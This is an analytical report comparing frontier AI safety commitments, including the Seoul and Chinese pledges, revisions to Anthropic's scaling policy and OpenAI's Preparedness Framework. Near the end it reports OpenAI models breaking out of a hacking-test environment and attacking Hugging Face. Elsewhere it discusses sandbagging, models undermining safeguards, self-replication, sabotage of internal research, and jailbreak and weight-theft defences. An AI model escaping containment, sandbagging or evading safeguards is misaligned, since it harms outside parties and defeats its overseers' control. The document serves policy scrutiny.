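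Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two documents and found similar and sometimes identical language, which he took as good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. Both sets of signatories promise to red-team their models, manage risks across a model's life cycle, and publish information about a model's capabilities and limits. The Seoul list of best practices ends with "the world's greatest challenges", and the last Chinese commitment, in English translation, ends with "the most pressing challenges faced by society".

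The Chinese commitments differ most from the Seoul commitments on Seoul's strongest provisions. The Chinese companies promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines", but they do not mention intolerable risk or promise to withhold a model or stop developing it. They also have no deadline for publishing a framework. They single out areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law for testing large models, which suggests more concern with reliability in ordinary use than with catastrophe. Singer's tentative explanation is that Beijing wants AI to support economic growth and may find red lines too restrictive.

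The Chinese text goes further in some respects. It requires red-teaming before a model's release or update, whereas Seoul's red-teaming clause sets no timing. It also covers training-data poisoning, infrastructure penetration testing, emergency response and safety measures for open-source projects, all of which matter to companies that give their models away.

China's commitments also came with a follow-up that the Seoul text lacks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the think tank asked signatories to report on their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as references. Neither agreement has a penalty for breaking it. But Singer notes that earlier recommendations and a pledge from working groups of the same alliance formed the basis of Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.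 Its members therefore have some reason to expect that voluntary promises will later become law.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit was the deadline for the Seoul commitments, but it produced no successor to them. More than sixty countries signed its final statement, while the United States and Britain abstained. Concordia AI described the statement as mainly about developing AI and judged that the summit had failed to achieve concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul. According to MLex, the OECD launched a tool on 7 February 2025 for companies to publish what they do under a separate G7 code of conduct, with support from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google.

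At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments on a different subject. They agreed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve model testing across languages and cultures.

Neither summit formally renewed or cancelled the Seoul commitments. When the technology minister Feryal Clark was asked in July 2025 how Britain would make companies honour them, Clark said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark did not announce any check on compliance.

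Meanwhile, several companies were revising the documents they had promised to use to carry out the commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, and paragraph IV makes no exception for competitors' actions.

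### Seoul compared with the White House text

| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and risks | Models more powerful than the frontier; risks from weapons to bias | Models that match or exceed the frontier; mainly severe risks |
| Trigger | A major new release | A threshold set by the company |
| Required action | Test and report | Keep risks below the threshold, or do not develop or deploy |
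| Verb and exceptions | "Commit" and "will"; some reporting exceptions | "Will" and "commit"; "as appropriate" appears four times |
| Who decides and checks | The company decides; no assigned checker | The company decides; it must explain any outside role |
| Changing the text | No procedure | Approaches may change, with public reasons |

As written, the Seoul commitments are stronger than the White House commitments. They apply during development, so a company cannot avoid them entirely by keeping a model for internal use. They also require a company to withhold a model in some circumstances, which none of the eight White House commitments does. Unlike the White House commitments, they contain no clause that ends them once regulation comes into force.

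The White House text, however, is more specific about testing. It lists the dangers that companies must test for, whereas the Seoul commitments let each company decide which severe risks to cover and how much risk is intolerable. A company that sets a very high threshold may never have to stop, though the duty to do so is real for one that sets a low threshold. How much the Seoul commitments constrain a company therefore depends on what it wrote in its own framework and how easily it can change that framework.

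## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between September 2023 and the end of 2025. All four versions remain on Anthropic's website, so anyone can compare them.

### Version 1.0, September 2023

Anthropic limited the first version of its policy to catastrophes, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

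- ASL-1: models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2: models with early signs of dangerous abilities, for example one that gives information about biological weapons too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its flagship at the time, at this level.
- ASL-3: models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.
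- ASL-4 and above: left undefined.

Each level had containment measures, which Anthropic needed before it could train or store such a model, and deployment measures, which it needed before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. For ASL-3, the containment measures were mostly security measures, which had to make criminals and terrorists unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and states unable to do so "without significant expense". Before deployment, world-class experts had to attack the system, probably for dozens of hours per topic, and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

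The pause commitment followed from these requirements. If Anthropic could build more capable models than it could protect, it would stop scaling them up or delay their release. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

A pause is only useful if the company notices the danger in time, so version 1.0 set a testing schedule. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without better techniques. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, so that a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would face the next before it became dangerous. The tests also had to allow for a thief improving a stolen model, so a model counted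 as having a dangerous ability if further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training could bring it out.

The autonomy threshold was unusually concrete. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as building a fake copy of Anthropic's online service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3.

If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume once the measures were in place, or if it found that the test had been too cautious and changed the policy. The board had to approve any change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help hold the company accountable.

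Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4, and the tests for its warning signs, before training an ASL-3 model, to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and not to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

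### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

On 15 October 2024, alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

1. It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
2. It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.
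3. Some tests left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
4. It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking its compliance.

Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had criticised the bug bounties, doubted part of this in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). Anthropic said there was a "low" risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, but it had said in its report on Claude 3 that it probably had done so. An Anthropic employee who worked on the update replied that the underestimate was significant, but that the models were too far below the thresholds for it to matter. Stein-Perlman also thought better testing was unlikely to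 have shown a model crossing a threshold.

Stein-Perlman also found a promise missing from Anthropic's list. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller account of its security measures after the RAND Corporation, a research institute, released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not published its account by October. This omission probably mattered more than the three-day delay, but it is harder to call a breach because the promise had no deadline.

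In version 2.0, Anthropic relaxed or removed the rules it had failed to meet in three of the four disclosed lapses. It may have learned that those rules were impractical, or it may have lowered its requirements to match what it was already doing. The reasons it gave for each change are the best available evidence of which explanation is right.

### Version 2.0: testing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the testing interval from three months to six, one of the main changes listed in its changelog, but kept the fourfold rule. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over developing better methods. Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being but objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, so one could start late without breaking the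 rule. Stein-Perlman also worried that as progress sped up, a company might release a model based on tests that were months old. The longer interval is a weaker commitment, even if it improved the tests.

Anthropic also replaced the 1 percent rule and the sixfold buffer with general requirements. Its testers must match the efforts of realistic attackers and informally estimate how much the results would improve with further training. The company said that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. The fourth lapse suggests that the second reason was true. But this change, too, weakened the policy, because the buffer had justified testing at fourfold intervals. Without it, a model could pass one assessment and become dangerous before the next.

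A third change to testing, unlike the first two, strengthened the policy on balance, because it put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Version 1.0 relied on tests chosen in advance. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must argue in writing that a model is far enough below each threshold, and if it cannot, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger too soon, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The drawback is that outsiders have less to check against, because Anthropic decides what counts as a convincing argument.

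### Version 2.0: thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 and made it a "checkpoint". When a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic must test it further and "aims" to have ASL-3 security by then. The company had come to believe that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not call for ASL-3. Stein-Perlman noted that the new policy barely addressed models that might copy themselves out of the company's control or scheme against it. The change weakens the policy, though it might be a sensible correction if the original level was too low.

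In its place, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such a model could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them. A model crosses it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic measured as two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate in a single year. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year in that period, with a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training. Two years of such growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

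Stein-Perlman objected that nobody can measure effective compute directly, and that a company that waited to see it grow 1,000-fold in a year would by then be moving even faster. The policy partly addresses the second objection by also counting projected growth. A commenter on the same post thought the threshold was weaker than its predecessor because it was much higher. It is probably fairer to say that losing the autonomy trigger weakened the policy and the new threshold strengthened it, because the new threshold covers a danger that version 1.0 had left for ASL-4.

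Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards to describe results instead of specific measures, so that it could adapt them as it learned more. It removed the reference to dozens of hours of expert attack and stated in a footnote that the standard sets no number of hours and no pass mark. It also replaced a requirement to keep records of use for 30 days with "any necessary retention of logs".

Stein-Perlman reports that a critic from SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman at first agreed that the security standard was too vague, and said that decisions depended on little more than the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Another commenter replied that the new text was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to stop. Stein-Perlman then accepted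 that committing to particular measures in advance could waste effort on the wrong ones, but added that a strong version of the looser approach needs outside auditors. Version 2.0 promises a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that the safeguards work, so its version of the looser approach is weaker.

Several smaller edits appear in the changelog as clarifications:

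- "ASL" now refers only to a set of safeguards, where it had also referred to models. This is clearer.
- The security standard lists the attackers it covers, from activists to corporate spies. This is also clearer.
- State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are now out of scope, so the promise to make theft expensive for states has gone. Anthropic also dropped an ASL-2 promise to guard against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's output, because ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. These edits are weaker.
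- Models for internal use and trusted users no longer have to pass intensive attack by experts. Access controls and monitoring are enough, because Anthropic wanted safeguards to fit the setting. This is weaker as well.

The clearest gains are in governance. Anthropic must now write a Capability Report on what a model can do and, when stricter safeguards apply, a Safeguards Report on how it meets them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to proceed, but if they do, the board and the Trust must receive the reports first. Anthropic also publishes summaries. The company said that collecting the evidence in one place would give decision-makers a fuller picture and make it easier to get feedback. It also added outside expert advice, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2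 safeguards. The additions do not include the third-party audits that Stein-Perlman wanted.

### What the changelog left out

Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the changelog does not list three changes relevant to that commitment.

The most complicated change is to the rule on pausing training. Version 1.0 of the policy required Anthropic to halt training immediately if containment measures were missing. Under version 2.0, Anthropic first looks for interim measures that give "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these measures. If none will do, the company withdraws the model or deletes its weights, which it expects to do only rarely. It also pauses training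 of any new model at least as capable as the one that lacks adequate security. The promise on deletion is firmer than in version 1.0, which only required executives to consider it. On balance, the change weakens the policy, because two company officers can now avoid a halt by judging that a substitute is good enough.

The promise to plan the company's finances around a possible pause also disappeared. Version 2.0 says only that Anthropic will "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about pauses. Setting expectations costs nothing, but a company that has not saved for a pause may be unable to afford one.

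The third omission is a competitor clause. If another developer crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that it would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Version 1.0 had ruled out this reasoning except in an extreme emergency. Stein-Perlman found the idea acceptable but wanted a more painful form of acknowledgement, such as an estimate of the deaths per year that Anthropic's decision might cause. Anthropic weakened its policy further in February 2026, when version 3.0 turned some of its unilateral commitments into what GovAI describes as recommendations for the whole industry.

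### Version 2.1, March 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. It adds a threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The existing threshold, which covers help to people with basic technical training, became CBRN-3. The new threshold strengthens the policy, though Anthropic had not yet worked out the ASL-4 safeguards it expected CBRN-4 to require.

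Anthropic also split the AI-research threshold in two. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI development now requires at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states. One that could automate an entry-level researcher's work requires ASL-3 security, and Anthropic dropped its earlier remark that it expected to need more. But it committed to explaining how it had dealt with the risk of such a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Previously it had only said it expected to do so. These changes roughly offset each other, so the split is best counted as making the policy clearer rather than stronger or weaker.

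The most disputed change was the end of the promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also covers older versions, that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that the promise therefore added needless complexity. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and describe the safeguards for a given threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. This gives the public much less warning than the original promise, which required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

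The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) raised the issue on the day Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later pointed out that the current version contained thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson answered that changes require the board's approval and consultation with the Trust.

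Both sides have a point. Anthropic recorded the decision in its changelog, and levels may well be an awkward way to group unrelated dangers. But the summary of version 2.1 on its website mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds and omits the stronger promise it replaced, so someone who read only the summary would not have known that the commitment had been weakened.

### Version 2.2 and the safeguards of May 2025

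On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed one footnote in its security standard. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines, regardless of skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

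Anthropic gave a reason for each danger that ASL-3 security addresses. For biological weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards, and it considered a widely shared jailbreak more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. For automated research, it worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

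This reasoning has gaps, because a single theft could spread a model widely if the thief published or sold the weights. Anthropic also did not say how many employees can request access, so outsiders can't tell whether the exclusion covers a handful or most of the technical staff. In the comments under the article on ASL-4, Lovely called the security change the more significant of the two retreats. The new security standard is weaker, although its definitions are more precise.

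Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Given the timing, Anthropic may have lowered the standard because its controls fell short of the old one. Preparing for ASL-3 may also have led the company to look closely at its threat models for the first time and find that one part made little sense. The changelog and the technical report on the safeguards lack the detail needed to settle the matter.

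*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as precautionary. The company had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and the rule introduced in version 2.0 required the stricter safeguards in that case. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under the ASL-2 standard.

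The deployment safeguards target universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a whole subject. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon takes long, repeated help, so it did not set out to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The main defence is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' prompts and Opus 4's answers and stop harmful exchanges as they happen. Slower monitoring systems look for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, watches black markets for such jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted users with legitimate needs can get exemptions.

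Anthropic acknowledged that these defences had limits. Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified fixes for them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who needs access to the model weights must identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. This makes it harder for an outsider who has hijacked one employee's account to reach the weights, and gives some protection against the insiders that version 2.2 excludes. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so once the limit is low enough, copying them out should take so long that someone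 notices. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary.

The security standard sets an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees will work on security, which Anthropic narrowly met with a reported 5.2 percent. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had put the figure at around 8 percent a year earlier and expected it to grow. The two counts may use different definitions, and the share can fall at a fast-growing company even as it hires more security staff.

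The safeguards are good evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. In version 1.0, Anthropic had warned that ASL-3 could become relevant within a year or two, and it built these expensive safeguards before it was sure it needed them. The release did not test the pause commitment, because Anthropic judged that the safeguards were ready in time.

### The tally

| Version | Stronger | Weaker | Clearer |
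|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Burden of proof on the company; AI-research threshold; capability and safeguards reports; outside advice and staff reporting | Six-month interval; no 1 percent rule or buffer; autonomy as a checkpoint; less specific safeguards; state theft and distillation; internal and trusted use; interim measures before a pause; no financial planning for a pause; competitor clause | Meaning of "ASL"; list of attackers |
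| 2.1 | Threshold for state weapons programmes | Next level no longer defined in advance | AI-research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | None | More insiders out of scope | None |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 3 |

Anthropic mostly added dangers to watch for and reports to write, and mostly gave up fixed numbers, advance notice and limits on its own discretion. Eleven changes weakened the policy, and Anthropic left three of them out of its changelog, the ones that concern the pause or the conditions for lowering safeguards. Someone else might divide or classify the changes differently, particularly those to the burden of proof and the interim measures.

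## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise before it had a Preparedness Framework. On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over four years.

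The pledge is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured. The four-year term also lets the company delay using most of the pledged computing power until 2027. Because the pledge covers a fifth of what OpenAI had secured in 2023, it becomes a smaller share of the company's total each year as OpenAI buys more chips.

Most of the evidence about what followed comes from insiders. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about six unnamed people, that executives had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its share of computing power never came close to 20 percent. This suggests the pledge was going badly after ten months. But OpenAI had promised the computing power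 to a research problem rather than one team, so on a literal reading it has until July 2027 to deliver.

### The beta version of December 2023

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included self-copying and AI research. Each category had four levels. For CBRN threats they were roughly these:

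- Low: the model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine.
- Medium: it gives experts meaningful help in making a known weapon.
- High: it gives such help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new threat.
- Critical: it gives such help to anyone at all, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

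OpenAI would score each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. If the score without safeguards was high, OpenAI had to tighten security against theft. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below. If that score was above high, OpenAI could continue only work to make the model safer.

If a new model could help a biology student make a known weapon, OpenAI might train it to refuse, add filters and test it again. The company could keep improving the model while its score was high, but could release it only once the score fell to medium. The rules also applied to forecasts. In one of the beta framework's examples, OpenAI predicts that a model will reach a critical score in cybersecurity when its training ends in six months, so it must stop training until it has safeguards that would lower the score.

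These rules are fairly firm, but their wording was inconsistent. In one passage only models at medium or below "can be deployed", while in another OpenAI is merely "aiming" for that level. The company could also count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard. It described its thresholds as speculative.

### Levels and thresholds in version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Version 2 has a change log with twelve entries, many of which include reasons for the change.

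OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because, it wrote, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens an unprecedented one. The removal matters mainly because the earlier release rule depended on one of the dropped levels. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

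OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the requirements behind that phrase as stronger than before, with some justification. Under the beta, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on the model with safeguards. OpenAI calls this approach flawed in the change log, presumably because a model that refuses test questions can score low even when a jailbreak would restore the ability. OpenAI now writes a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which it says parallel Anthropic's. The Safeguards Report covers the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.

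However, the framework does not define what a report must show to pass. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticised Anthropic's revisions, thought the new structure more sensible, but he noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text rarely mentions any level of assurance and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Under the old framework, outsiders could at least ask whether a model had scored medium, whereas now only OpenAI can say when a risk is small enough to count as sufficiently minimised.

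OpenAI also made some thresholds stricter and others looser. In the beta, a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity only if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 is stricter because a model reaches Critical if it can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". For biology, OpenAI now measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021. This is also stricter, because comparing the model with newer chatbots could make it look harmless. But a model that lets anyone make a known weapon is no longer Critical, and one that helps an expert create a new threat no longer meets any threshold unless the threat is highly dangerous.

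The third tracked category, AI self-improvement, is newly listed separately. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, the framework requires only better security. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, the company could produce three new generations in the first three months, before it was clear that the model had met the definition.

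### Persuasion and the research categories

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company's recent models had already reached medium in that category. Under the beta framework, the next level would have blocked release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It also considered many of the problems society-wide, and said it would address its own part by investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

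In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to AI persuasion but denied that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". Mowshowitz cited the beta's Critical level, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model that writes a good newspaper column but much weaker for one at the Critical level. The beta called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it is hard to see how that falls short of severe harm.

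OpenAI could have put persuasion in one of its new research categories, where it keeps dangers that it wants to study but does not yet track. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without direction
- sandbagging, or underperforming on safety tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats, which the beta had tracked

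Two of these, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, got little attention in the beta, and Stein-Perlman welcomed the greater emphasis on models that pursue their own goals inside the company. But the change weakens the rules on replication. Under the beta, a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems was at the critical level, and the company could not develop it further without adequate safeguards. Under version 2, the listed response is to make replication a tracked category. Until OpenAI does that, the framework does not require it to halt development because of this ability alone, however advanced the ability is.

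### Testing and outside checks

In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse, to find the worst they could do. Version 2 instead calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. It mentions fine-tuning for cases where OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. This test reflects what customers can do with a closed model better than what a thief could do, since a thief could fine-tune the stolen weights.

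The change log describes this as providing more detail. It leaves out several other losses:

- The beta required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, including during training. Version 2 ties tests mainly to deployment, and OpenAI picks a checkpoint during development if its forecasts justify one.
- Independent third parties "will" audit evaluations under the beta. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and if they are available.
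- The beta promised a monthly risk report to the company's leaders and board. Version 2 has no such schedule.

According to the log, OpenAI has "deprioritized" the safety drills it had planned to hold at least yearly, in favour of continuously testing its own safeguards with attacks.

Version 2 also widens the framework's scope by expressly covering powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the company must also have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it internally on a large scale.

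### The competitor clause

The beta had no competitor clause. In version 2, OpenAI considers what to do if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case, it writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Several conditions apply:

1. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
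3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to validate this.

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. Press reports usually say that a rival must release a dangerous system before the clause applies. This description slightly favors OpenAI, because the clause also covers a rival that only develops one. The conditions are real limits, and the third makes any use of the clause visible. The fourth is a low bar, however, because almost any safeguards are more protective than those of a rival that has none.

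OpenAI's reasoning is similar to Anthropic's for its own competitor clause, and it carries the risk raised by Stelling and colleagues that standards could fall across the industry. OpenAI meant the fourth condition to prevent such a "race to the bottom", and the condition should at least slow one down.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of competitors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This less noticed requirement may matter more in practice than the clause, because none of the four conditions applies to it. OpenAI could therefore give some weight to rivals' models in an ordinary release decision without invoking the clause or telling anyone. The change log lists both the clause and this requirement as a clarification of OpenAI's focus on marginal risk.

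### Whether a later version exists

Version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, though a review does not have to produce a new version. In May 2026, when it published its document on legal duties, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would "evolve" the document. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It also proposed that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its results. The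 posts from 7 October to 9 November on the company's news page, *Safety*, include no new version of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release.

### High-risk models, missing reports and short tests

OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI later said that it had set out plans the month before for stronger safeguards, further tests and work with outside experts.

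OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the rating on 5 February, the day the company released the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI extended that model's safeguards to a general-purpose model in March, according to a news summary titled *GPT-5.4 System Card*. In both areas, the company applied the stricter rules when a model reached the threshold, as the framework required.

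OpenAI has been less consistent in publishing safety reports. It released its deep research tool on 2 February 2025 but did not publish a system card, its usual report on a model's risks and tests, until 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Version 2 of the framework, published a day after GPT-4.1, commits OpenAI to disclosures only for "major deployments", so a similar omission today might not violate it.

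The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check an upcoming model, whereas earlier testers had had months. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In version 2, OpenAI says that more frequent releases require automated tests that can keep pace, along with occasional deeper studies. Neither version sets a minimum length for testing, so a one-week test could satisfy both.

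### Hugging Face and the ignored warnings

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, as one of two models involved. The other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

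On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned executives months earlier. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. Outside researchers also found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and users' chats, and said OpenAI initially dismissed them. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced internal complaints about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

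Yang's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the Times report, for the news site DoNews, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for concerns and acts at once on flaws that researchers send in. He also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some development. OpenAI had already conceded part of the employees' point in its August post on pacing, where it wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools.

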